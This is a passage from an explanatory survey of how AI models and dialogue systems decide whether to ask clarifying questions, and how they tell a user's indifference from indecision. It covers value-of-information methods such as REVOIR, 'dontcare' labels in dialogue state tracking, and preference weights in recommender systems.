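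In a second experiment, about 120 people imagined hearing an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they would be to ask or to act. Their ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. Making the possible mistake more serious, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, had a smaller effect. Under the formula, a third cabinet should make people more likely to ask, because it raises the chance that a blind guess is wrong from one in two to two in three. Perhaps people follow a simpler rule and ask whenever they are unsure, at least in imagined scenes where asking takes no effort.

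### Corrections before and after printing

In the hall example, a wrong flyer stayed wrong. Suppose instead that the volunteer notices the wrong hall in the draft and sends a correction, which lowers the value of the result by 1, just as answering a question does. Drafting first is then worth 10 in 70% of cases and 9 in the rest, or 9.7 on average, while asking first is always worth 9. Drafting is better because most volunteers never have to write a second message.

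This depends on the volunteer noticing a wrong hall. If they report it only 38% of the time, as participants in *Is That Clear?* did with planted errors, drafting first is worth about 8, and the assistant should ask. Drafting first is better only if the volunteer would catch the mistake at least about three times out of four. Stating the assumption makes that more likely, because "I've put the main hall" shows the volunteer which line to check.

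Drafting first is no longer better than asking once copies are printed. If having to replace 200 copies subtracts 8 from the value of the outcome, printing them with the main hall without asking is worth at most 7.6, even if the volunteer always spots the error, compared with 9 for asking. So the assistant can reasonably draft without asking, then confirm the hall before sending the file to the printer.

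On longer tasks, an answer becomes less useful as work accumulates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) gave AI agents tasks with a detail missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected steps. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On short tasks that involved using software tools, models from late 2025 solved 40% when a detail about the goal was never supplied, 78% when it was supplied after 10% of the steps, and 50% when it was supplied after 30%. By 70%, supplying the detail no longer helped.

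Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about inputs, such as which data source to use, stay useful until about halfway through a task. Their figures for the same short tasks hardly support this. Supplying an input detail raised the success rate by 13 percentage points at the 10% mark but by only 3 at the 30% mark. Missing rules stayed useful for longer. In code repair, supplying a rule at the 90% mark raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, probably because an agent can often apply a rule to work it has already done.

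### Asking whenever uncertainty is high

A common alternative is to ask whenever the assistant is unsure what the user means. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) does this with a method called Intent-Sim. A model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups measures how unclear the request is. The assistant asks about the requests with the highest entropy. For example, when the request was "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the simulated user meant awards won in 80% of the answers and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

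Zhang and Choi wanted to separate wrong answers caused by uncertainty about what the user means from those caused by missing factual knowledge, because asking the user a question can fix only the first kind. Their method, Intent-Sim, did best in four of six combinations of model and task, but its highest score was 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They tested GPT-3 and Llama 2, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

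The idea behind the method is still current, and it works best when every reading has its own right answer, as in the tasks Zhang and Choi used, which included factual questions and translation. When each misreading produces an error, uncertainty about the meaning is a fair proxy for the value of asking. In the flyer example, Intent-Sim would rank a question about the colour above one about the hall, unless the simulated volunteers replied that they didn't mind. Ten such replies would form a single group with zero entropy, and the assistant would not ask about the colour. The method can therefore detect indifference only if the model simulating the user sometimes gives replies that express no preference.

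Assistants that ask when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold have a related problem, because the threshold doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues used a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. An assistant that is 80% confident can expect to gain at most 0.2 points from asking about the animal and 2 from asking about the disease. If the penalty for asking is 0.5 points, it should ask only about the disease, but a fixed threshold would make it ask about both or neither. Across tasks that also included flight booking and shopping, the assistant that calculated the value of information matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the experiments set the penalty in advance, whereas an assistant making a flyer has to guess it.

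### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR, which prompts a language model to estimate the quantities in the formula. It requires no extra training, unlike assistants that learn by reinforcement to recover missing details. When answering questions, it works as follows:

1. **Belief.** The model writes five guesses at what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities. They approximate Bayes' rule, b_t(θ) ∝ b_{t−1}(θ) · P(message | θ).
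2. **Value of acting.** The model drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The average, weighted by the probabilities, is V_act.
3. **Value of asking.** The model writes five possible questions. For each question it plays the user under each of the five guesses, updates its belief after the simulated reply, drafts a new answer and scores that. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is V_ask.
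4. **Decision.** REVOIR asks the best question if V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise gives its answer.

If the user can correct the result, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt to V_act. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its top guess. For the hall, that chance would be 30%.

Whether REVOIR detects indifference depends on its starting guesses about what the volunteer wants. Suppose those guesses are blue, green, red and yellow, with equal probability, and a wrong colour carries a penalty of 2. Asking about the colour then appears to be worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so REVOIR will ask. The value falls to 0.12 only if the guesses also include the possibility that the volunteer doesn't mind, with a probability of 92%. Someone has to estimate separately how likely indifference is before the calculation can weigh it correctly.

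Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several screen versions. A simulated user had one version in mind, and a judging model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The results below are for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer ended the conversation.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
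|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 |
| REVOIR, small word allowance | 1.9 | 0.54 |
| REVOIR, large word allowance | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| Same system, but asking to reduce uncertainty | 2.0 to 9.1 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| Ordinary prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.54 |
| Model that has seen the right answer | 0 | 0.62 |

The methods that ask questions differ little in score. REVOIR's advantage is that it needs fewer questions. This fits the theory, because a system that asks to reduce uncertainty keeps asking after the answers have stopped improving the result. With the larger GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty scored almost as well as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

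REVOIR also asked less when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With a large word allowance, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, while those of a method that asked until its uncertainty was low enough rose from 3.9 to 9.9. But the simulated users checked every answer against what they had meant. Relying on corrections, as REVOIR does, would be riskier with real users who overlook mistakes.

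The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a simulated kitchen, where an agent cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it could read and 56% for new users. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the profiles, REVOIR satisfied only 50% to 52%, so they account for roughly half of its lead. Even for a new user, the profiles help the assistant guess what people tend to want, so it has less to ask about. ADAPT scores only preferences the user has, so it doesn't measure how well REVOIR handles details the user doesn't care about.

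More reasoning did not lead models to ask more clarifying questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini an ordinary prompt on CondAmbigQA and varied its reasoning effort over five levels. Above the "low" level it asked very few, and its scores improved little and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the additional effort mostly to compose a better answer and little of it to decide whether to ask.

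Covering several readings in one answer can be a sensible alternative to asking. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned for longer and answered without asking, it outscored every method that asked questions, often by covering several readings. For the Santa question, it listed four productions with their actors. The scoring favoured this approach because it did not penalise length, but a list of four actors is also less trouble for most users than a clarifying question. The approach doesn't work for the volunteer's flyer, which has to name a single hall.

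Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user, who answered a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still scored well. Such replies are noise in this test because the simulated user always has a definite meaning in mind. The same words may be a complete and accurate answer from a volunteer who has just been asked about the colour.

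### Indifference and indecision

Suppose the assistant asks whether the flyer should be blue or green, and the volunteer replies, "Either is fine." The volunteer may find the two equally good or may be unable to decide. An indifferent volunteer loses nothing whichever colour the assistant picks, but an undecided one may come to prefer the other colour once the flyers are up.

Eliaz and Ok bring in a third option to infer from people's choices which of these states they are in. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) explains that a person who is indifferent between two options treats them alike in every other comparison. If they prefer a third option to one of the two, they also prefer it to the other, and the same holds if they consider it worse.

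Someone with no preference between two options may be undecided rather than indifferent. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of a person who prefers pepperoni to mushroom on a pizza, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If they found anchovy exactly as good as each of the other two, pepperoni and mushroom would have to be equally good. Since they prefer pepperoni, they must be undecided in at least one of the comparisons with anchovy.

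A quicker method is the small-improvement test, which adds a slight advantage to one of the options. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, traces the idea to Leonard Savage, who suggested in 1954 that small sums of money could reveal indifference. If a person is indifferent between blue and green, even a tiny bonus on either colour will decide their choice. If they prefer blue, a small enough bonus on green won't change their choice. If they are undecided, they would rather have blue with a bonus than blue without one, but the bonus doesn't settle whether they want blue or green.

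| The volunteer is | Blue would be ready slightly sooner | Green would be ready slightly sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | "Blue, then" | "Green, then" |
| Secretly in favour of blue | "Blue, then" | "Actually, I'd rather have blue" |
| Undecided | "I'm still not sure" | "I'm still not sure" |

The test is less reliable in a conversation than on paper. The advantage has to be large enough for the volunteer to notice but too small to outweigh a real preference, and the assistant doesn't know where those limits are. An undecided volunteer may also say "Blue, then" just to finish. Philosophers disagree about whether the third pattern shows a gap in someone's ranking or only a blurred boundary between "better" and "equally good". The assistant can ignore that disagreement because it would treat the volunteer the same way in both cases.

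Putting off a decision is another sign of indecision. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants could delay their choices. Most of those who did behaved as if they chose only when one option was clearly best and waited when they couldn't compare the options. Participants who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness. An indifferent person has no such reason to wait. So "Either is fine" suggests indifference when the user adds "go ahead", but indecision when they add "let me think about it".

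Hesitation is harder to interpret. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, people who could pick one or both of two cards picked both 16% of the time. Picking both took 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 seconds for a single pick. They may have found those pairs harder to choose between, or they may have needed the time for a second click. The design also assumes that people can compare any two cards. A participant who couldn't might have ticked both, so some of the ties that Gerasimou counted may have been indecision.

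All these methods assume that the preference, or the lack of one, exists before anyone asks. But there is good evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. Ok and Tserenjigmid note that people often choose differently in what seem to be identical situations, even moments apart, and that some of this may be deliberate experimentation. The available options also influence the choice. Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982 that people torn between two products became more likely to pick one of them when offered a third that was plainly worse than it. If the volunteer is choosing between a photograph and a drawing for the flyer, adding a blurry photograph could make them favour the sharp one.

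### Responding to "either is fine"

If the volunteer is indifferent, another question about the colour is worth nothing. The assistant should choose a colour based on minor advantages, such as cheaper ink or more readable text. It also shouldn't store the choice as a preference and make every later flyer blue, because even a volunteer who answers "blue" may not like it any better than green.

If the volunteer is undecided, asking again is no more useful, because they have no answer to give. They need drafts to compare. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the volunteer is undecided between the photograph and the drawing, and would find one of them worse by 4 points after seeing both. A guess would produce the worse one half the time, so showing two drafts gains 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 points on average. That is worthwhile if the effort of looking at a second draft is worth less than 0.6 points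 to the volunteer, which is probably true when the drafts are single pages.

Because the drafts can shape the user's preference, the assistant should make them equally finished, describe them in equally neutral terms, and leave out a weak third draft that would make one of the others look better. It can't remove its influence altogether, since one draft has to come first.

The assistant usually won't know which of these cases it faces, and for a colour it isn't worth finding out. It can write, "I've used blue because the text is easier to read. I can switch to green any time before it goes to the printer on Friday." An indifferent volunteer doesn't have to reply, an undecided one has until Friday to look at it, and one who secretly wanted green knows they can still have it. But "either" covers only the two colours offered, so the assistant shouldn't take the reply as permission to use red.

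## How dialogue systems label "I don't care"

An assistant that gets the reply "either is fine" has to record it, or it will ask the same question again. Designers of booking systems had this problem long before chatbots, and they gave the reply its own label. Researchers have since labelled thousands of such replies.

### Slots and their two special values

To convert a conversation into a database search, a booking system keeps a list of slots, such as food, area and price, and updates their values after every turn. Researchers call this dialogue state tracking, and the program that does it a tracker. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a restaurant system with five areas, three price ranges and 91 kinds of food. A slot can also hold the value "none", which means the user has yet to specify a valid value, or "dontcare", which means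 the user has no preference.

Suppose a caller wants to eat in the north of a town, and the system asks about the food and then about the price.

| The caller says | Food | Area | Price | The system's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhere in the north" | none | north | none | Ask about the food |
| "I don't care", when asked about the food | dontcare | north | none | Ask about the price |
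| "Cheap", when asked about the price | dontcare | north | cheap | Search for cheap restaurants in the north, whatever they serve |

If the tracker leaves the food at "none" after the caller's second reply, the system will needlessly ask about it again. If it sets the price to "dontcare" as well, the system will skip that question and may suggest an expensive restaurant, even though the price matters to the caller.

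A tracker needs the system's question to interpret "I don't care". The words don't mention food, and in reply to a question about price they would fill the price slot instead.

In a search, the system can ignore a slot marked "dontcare", but other tasks need a value. *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for cinema times and answers "whatever" when the chatbot asks which film. The chatbot then has to pick a film itself, and asking again would only confuse and annoy the user. The paper takes "whatever" to mean both that any value is acceptable and that the user wants the system to decide, so the label "dontcare" doesn't separate indifference from delegation.

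The label "none" covers even more cases, including a caller who has a favourite food but hasn't mentioned it yet, one who expects the usual option, and one who will never care. Even if a tracker labels every slot correctly, its labels don't show what a caller wants for a slot they haven't mentioned.

### Matching the reply to the question

Henderson and colleagues' DSTC2 challenge compared trackers on about 3,200 phone calls to automated restaurant guides. The callers were 184 paid crowd workers. Crowd workers also transcribed the calls. The researchers corrected a program's interpretation of each utterance by hand, and fixed rules then turned the results into labels. The test calls came from a dialogue system that did not appear in the training data.

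*Incremental LSTM-based Dialog State Tracker* (Zilka and Jurcicek, 2015) reports that "dontcare" was the most frequent value for food, making up about 25% of the correct food labels in the test data. The paper's tracker, which processed each call word by word, got 81% of these cases right, while another tracker that processed whole turns got 91%. Zilka and Jurcicek concluded that their tracker had not properly learned to connect a reply with the question before it. When they replaced its predictions of "dontcare" and "none" with the other tracker's, the share of turns in which it got all of the caller's constraints right rose from 72% to 75%. The best tracker at the time reached 78%.

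In the development data, which came from other dialogue systems, "dontcare" made up only 15% of the food labels. The callers had similar tasks, so the difference probably comes from the systems. A system that asks about food more often gives callers more chances to say they don't care. So the 25% figure is a poor estimate of how many diners are indifferent to what they eat.

Henderson and colleagues also labelled the calls a second way, to test whether a tracker could predict what callers wanted before they said it. Each slot received the value the caller would settle on next. If a caller first mentioned food in the fourth turn, by saying "I don't care", the food slot counted as "dontcare" from the start. Predicting that label comes close to inferring indifference from silence, but only for slots the caller eventually talks about. The challenge's main scores used the ordinary labels.

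### Labels that annotators missed or disputed

Later research moved to MultiWOZ, a collection of more than 10,000 written dialogues about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. One crowd worker played the customer, while another played the booking system and filled in the slots during the conversation. The slot labels contained so many mistakes that several teams have published corrections.

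In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had other workers recheck the dialogues. The most common correction, made 6,279 times, changed "none" to "dontcare". The next most common was made 2,011 times. In one dialogue, the customer wrote "No particular price range", but the price slot stayed at "none". The worker playing the system may not have noticed any difference, because either label leaves price out of the search. Another 1,049 corrections changed "dontcare" to "none".

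In *MultiWOZ 2.3*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2020) blamed inconsistent labels on annotators who interpreted the same dialogues differently. They set another 563 slot values to "dontcare", using a list of phrases that included "any", "does not matter" and "not really". A list like this makes labels more consistent, but the meaning of a phrase can depend on the question it answers. "Not really" expresses indifference after "Do you have a preference?", but it means no after "Do you need parking?"

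In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) themselves checked the 2,000 validation and test dialogues instead of relying on crowd workers. They changed 1,614 slot values to "dontcare" and 2,846 to "none". In one case, the customer had written only "I am planning a trip in Cambridge", but a human annotator had labelled them as not caring whether their hotel had internet.

Ye and colleagues found some cases hard to settle even on a careful reading. If a customer writes that a hotel "does not need to have internet", the correct label for the internet slot could be "no" or "dontcare". Choosing "no" rules out every hotel that has internet, which few travellers would want. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) describes a similar failure by a tracker built on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. When a customer asked for a place that "doesn't need to have free parking", the tracker recorded "no" and the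 search found nothing.

Trackers trained on MultiWOZ often missed "dontcare". Han and colleagues tested one called TRADE, which detected 33% of the "dontcare" cases with the MultiWOZ 2.1 labels and 42% with their own. With either set, it detected about 99% of the "none" cases. Even with the better labels, a booking system using TRADE would have asked many customers about things they had already said didn't matter.

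Eric and colleagues found that another tracker mistook "dontcare" for "none" 331 times with the original labels and 748 times with the corrected ones. They suggest that their corrections made the label harder to learn. Part of the increase may be because the corrected data has more "dontcare" labels to miss.

### Language models as trackers

ChatGPT made the opposite mistake, using "dontcare" where it didn't belong. In January 2023, Heck, Lubis and colleagues tested it on the 1,000 test dialogues of MultiWOZ 2.1, with a description of the slots but no worked examples (*ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, 2023). It detected far more of the real "dontcare" cases than a specialised tracker. But when it filled a slot that should have stayed at "none", it wrote "dontcare" about 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the specialised tracker. Heck and colleagues think the wording of their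 prompt was the likely cause.

In some of these errors, ChatGPT recorded indifference that the customer hadn't expressed. When one customer asked for a taxi from a pizza restaurant, it recorded that they didn't care which hotel they stayed in or what kind of attraction they visited. When another declined a restaurant booking, it recorded that they had no preference about the day, time or number of people.

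A third error is easier to defend. The system had asked a train passenger for a destination, a day and a time. The passenger gave only Cambridge and Tuesday, and ChatGPT marked the departure and arrival times "dontcare". Someone who ignores a direct question about the time gives better evidence of indifference than someone who was never asked. But after learning that trains ran every hour from 5:09 to 23:09, the passenger asked for one after 20:15. They may have wanted an evening train all along or formed the preference only then. Either way, "none" would have been the safer label, because it would have left the question open.

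Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, saw the same tendency in Llama-3-8B, a small open model. With only three worked examples in its prompt, the model first marked all of a service's slots "dontcare" and then updated them as the user supplied details. It didn't do this with ten examples. Leaving unmentioned slots at "none" is a labelling convention, and the model may have needed more examples to learn it.

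*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on MultiWOZ 2.1, again without worked examples. The table shows the percentage of cases each model labeled correctly.

| Model | Correct label is "dontcare" | Correct label is "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 94.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.5 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 86.0 |
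| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.7 | 88.2 |

The two best models still missed about a quarter of the "dontcare" cases, although some of these misses may be due to mistakes in the 2.1 labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have had a more general problem with the task, since it also correctly identified only 21% of the values it could copy from the user's words.

Even a model that scores high on "none" can produce many false "dontcare" labels, because a typical conversation leaves most slots unmentioned. Suppose there are 2,000 unmentioned slots for every 100 that the user is indifferent about. GPT-4o would correctly label about 75 of the 100, but it would also fill about 104 of the 2,000. If it wrote "dontcare" in 35% of those, as ChatGPT did in 2023, 36 of its "dontcare" labels would be false, about a third of the total. Song and colleagues don't break down the errors on "none", so the true share could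 be higher or lower.

Song and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write remarks by a second customer, which they added to the dialogues. In one, the first customer asked for a Mediterranean restaurant and the second enthusiastically suggested looking in the centre. The tested model then marked the area "dontcare", although neither customer had expressed indifference about it.

Current assistants usually act on a conversation directly, without writing out a list of slots. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for equivalent information inside eight open models by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before each wrote its database query. The classifiers identified which slots the user had constrained, with scores of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the models' queries often didn't reflect this information. Across five of the models, only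 32% of queries were exactly right, and a controller that used the classifiers to edit the queries raised this to 62%. An assistant that knows which slots the user has constrained still has to work out why the user hasn't constrained the others.

Users can also become indifferent about something they asked for earlier. When a customer who had wanted the centre of town said that "any area is fine", the Qwen-based tracker described in *ESAinsTOD* kept searching in the centre. Dokme and Heck's experiments suggest a possible reason, since a value the user had replaced still influenced the models' choices several turns later. Dropping a requirement altogether may be even harder for a model, because no new value counteracts the old one.

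So language models still confuse the two labels, at least up to the generation of GPT-4o. Newer models probably confuse them less often, since the larger models in these tests did much better than most of the small ones.

### Indifference on instruction

The people in these dialogues were mostly following instructions. Henderson and colleagues assigned their callers restaurants to find, with constraints on area, price and food. They acknowledge that paid callers behave differently from people who need the information, and recommend testing on real users. Researchers also gave the MultiWOZ customers their goals.

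A worker playing a diner won't eat the meal or pay for it, so if the system asks about price and the worker's goal doesn't mention it, they can honestly answer "I don't care" without thinking. A real diner might consider their budget and discover a preference. These dialogues are therefore good evidence of how people express indifference, but not of how often they are indifferent or what about. Simulated users have the same problem when researchers tell them to have no preference.

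The dialogues are even less informative about silence. A worker who hasn't mentioned price may not have reached that part of the goal yet, or the goal may not include it. The tracker's label is "none" in both cases. Comparing the unmentioned slots with the workers' goals could distinguish the two cases, but Han and colleagues found that the recorded goals didn't match the descriptions the workers had read. In one example, the start and end of a taxi ride were missing. Even with perfect records, the comparison would show how people work through a list of instructions, while Grice's argument is about speakers who have their own wishes.

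Trackers also start from a predefined list of slots. A few slots are enough for a restaurant guide, but an assistant asked for a flyer has to identify the relevant details before it can label them. A tracker with slots for colour, paper size and layout could label every slot correctly and still miss the allergen notice.

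## What recommender systems learn about unstated preferences

When a caller says "I don't care" about the food, a booking system can record only whether the caller minds. Recommender systems, which suggest films, restaurants or products, instead estimate a number for how much an attribute matters to a person, separately from which value of it the person likes. They can often do this from past behaviour, without asking.

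### Weights and values

The simplest model is a weighted sum. Let v_k(o) be how much a person likes what option o offers on attribute k, and let w_k be how much that attribute matters to them. The option is then worth

U(o) = Σ_k w_k · v_k(o)

An attribute with a weight of zero adds nothing to the weighted sum, so a weight near zero represents indifference. Someone can like valet parking far more than a car park and still give parking so little weight that it never affects where they eat.

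*A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004) describes the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken restaurant guide built on this distinction. For each user, it stores one distribution over attributes, which supplies their weights, and a separate distribution over the values of each attribute.

| Attribute | Weight | Probabilities of some values |
|---|---|---|
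| Cuisine | 0.4 | Italian 0.35, Turkish 0.25, French 0.2 |
| Price range | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 for each of five ranges |
| Parking | 0.1 | Valet 0.5, street 0.4, car park 0.1 |

The system multiplies each attribute's weight by the probability of the restaurant's value for that attribute, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by how often Homer has accepted that restaurant before. Suppose an Italian restaurant with a car park and a French one with valet parking are alike in everything else. Cuisine and parking give the Italian restaurant 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15 and the French one 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. The Italian restaurant ranks higher, even though Homer's taste in parking is more pronounced than his taste in food. If parking had the same weight as cuisine, the French restaurant would rank higher, with 0.28 to the Italian one's 0.18.

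Separate weights are most useful for people whose choices vary. Someone who wants Italian food one night and Chinese the next ends up with similar probabilities for both, as does someone who eats anything. But the first person names a cuisine every time, so cuisine gets a high weight and the system keeps asking about it.

The weights start from general knowledge, such as that price usually matters more than parking. When a user accepts a restaurant, the system slightly raises the weights of the attributes they specified in that conversation, then rescales all the weights, which slightly lowers those of the unspecified attributes. Not mentioning an attribute therefore counts as weak evidence of indifference, which builds up over many conversations. If the user answers a question about parking with "I don't care", the system sets the weight for parking to zero, but only for that conversation.

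The system asks about the most heavily weighted attributes first, which gives users more chances to specify them. One drawback is that an attribute that starts with a low weight may keep it partly because the system seldom asks about it.

Thompson and colleagues tested the system on 24 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, who each used it about 15 times to find somewhere to eat. It learned from each conversation with 13 of them but not with the other 11. With learning, the average number of exchanges per conversation fell from 8.7 to 5.5 and the time from 181 to 96 seconds. Without it, exchanges rose from 7.6 to 10.3 and the time from 132 to 152 seconds. Part of the final gap between the groups therefore comes from the comparison group getting slower, perhaps because those users tired of the same suggestions and explored more.

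The study doesn't show that the system learned what its users were indifferent to. The share of its questions about attributes they didn't care about did not fall noticeably in either group, as it should have if the system had learned this. Users said they didn't care about an attribute only about once in every two conversations, and six never did, so the system had little to learn from.

### Ten notebooks

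Suppose a shop stocks equal numbers of red and blue notebooks at the same price, and a customer has bought five of each. Perhaps the customer doesn't care about colour and takes whichever notebook is nearest. Or they may be buying for two people, one who insists on red and one who insists on blue, in which case the colour of every notebook matters.

Suppose a customer buys ten items, five red and five of another colour. An indifferent customer who picks at random will buy exactly five of each about 25% of the time, while one who buys equally for two people with different favourites always will. The even split is therefore about four times as likely if the customer is buying for two. A shopkeeper who was 90% sure the customer was indifferent, and thought buying for two was the only alternative, should now be 69% sure. The split all but rules out a strong favourite, since someone who chose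 red nine times out of ten would buy five of each less than 0.2% of the time.

The shopkeeper could learn much more by changing the stock. If 80% of the notebooks were blue, an indifferent customer's next ten would include about eight blue ones, with only a 2.6% chance of exactly five. A customer buying for two people would still take five of each. If the customer did take five of each, the probability of indifference would fall from 69% to about 6%. Receipts would also help if they showed that the customer always bought a red and a blue notebook together. A small discount on red would help too, because an indifferent customer would choose the cheaper notebooks.

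The shopkeeper could instead ask what the notebooks are for. The answer "They're for my twins" explains the colours better than an answer to "Do you prefer red or blue?" *Generating Usage-related Questions for Preference Elicitation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Kostric, Balog and Radlinski, 2021) recommends asking about planned use because people who are new to a type of product may not know which attributes matter, but can usually describe what they want to do with it.

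A weighted sum that scores each notebook separately can't represent the preference of the customer with twins, because the value of a red notebook depends on what is already in the basket. Thompson and colleagues recognised two similar kinds of preference and left both out of their system. Some people care about combinations, such as a diner who accepts restaurants in San Francisco only if they have valet parking. If that diner mostly eats elsewhere, parking could have a low overall weight but still determine which San Francisco restaurants are acceptable. Other people want variety and would rather not hear the same suggestion again too soon.

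Researchers now train language models to infer users' preference weights from their choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user wanted. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The sign gives the direction of the preference and the size gives its strength, so zero means indifference. An ideal assistant assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

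These probabilities distinguish a user who doesn't care about stops from one whose preference the assistant doesn't know. If the assistant has no information about that preference and considers all five weights equally likely, their average is zero. The average is also zero if the assistant is certain that the user doesn't care. The recommendation ignores stops in both cases, but asking about them could improve it only in the first, so an assistant that stores only the average can't tell whether to ask.

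Tsvilodub and colleagues compared versions of a small model, Gemma-2 9B. The version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on the user's actual choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model did little better than chance, which is one in three. The ideal assistant's recommendations may be better training data because they reflect only what the evidence supports so far, whereas a user's choice can depend on weights that nobody could have inferred yet. The figures measure agreement on flights, not how well the models recognised a weight of zero. The simulated users also had fixed weights, while a real traveller's may change from one week to the next, for example when booking for a colleague.

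### Reacting to an example

Choices reveal preferences only about attributes that differ between the options. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. All the best matches weigh around three kilograms, so the shopper never thinks to ask for a lighter one. A recommender would be wrong to infer that the shopper doesn't care about weight, because its own list kept the shopper from considering it.

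One remedy is critiquing, in which the system shows an example early on and the person says what is wrong with it, instead of filling in a form. Viappiani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who is looking for a home near a university. These are four of the seven on offer:

| Home | Rent in francs | Minutes to the university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 400 | 17 | Yes |
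| Studio | 600 | 5 | No |
| Apartment | 600 | 14 | No |
| Larger-rent apartment | 800 | 7 | No |

A student looking for housing says only that the rent should be low. She would also like an unfurnished home less than ten minutes away, and she doesn't care what type it is. Of the homes available, a studio suits her best. If a form asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may answer "apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The system then steers her away from the studio. If it shows her a 400-franc room instead of asking about type, she can object to the furniture and then to the distance, which leads to the studio.

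Her answer to the form is what the decision theorist Ralph Keeney calls a means objective, a goal that stands in for the real one. So asking about something the user doesn't care about can waste time and also produce a false preference, which the system then treats as real.

Critiquing has the same blind spot as the laptop list if every example looks alike. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions that are not the best match so far but could become so if the person had one more preference. They estimate the chance of this as

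p = 1 − Π_i (1 − P_i · δ_i)

Here P_i is the probability that the person has an unstated preference about attribute i, so 1 − P_i is the probability of indifference. δ_i is the chance that such a preference would rank the home above all those that currently beat it. The studio's values of δ are 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. With P_i set to 0.5 for every attribute, the studio scores 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 49%. No other home scores higher, so the system shows the studio alongside the cheap room.

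In a study of 40 students using a real housing database, such suggestions raised the students' chance of finding the home they liked best by up to 78%, for about the same effort. The students went through the whole database afterwards to identify that home.

The method assumes that people mention a preference only when they can see acceptable options that differ on it and when mentioning it would change the result. Silence is therefore good evidence of indifference when both conditions hold. A student who says nothing about furniture after seeing a suitable unfurnished studio and a furnished room probably doesn't mind, but her silence before seeing them is much weaker evidence.

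People often add to their first request. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021) cites logs from a film recommender in which 41.1% of users refined the preferences they had first stated. GroupLens, the lab behind the study, explains in *how do people ask for recommendations* that users of its film site could speak or type whatever they liked in reply to "What are you looking for?"

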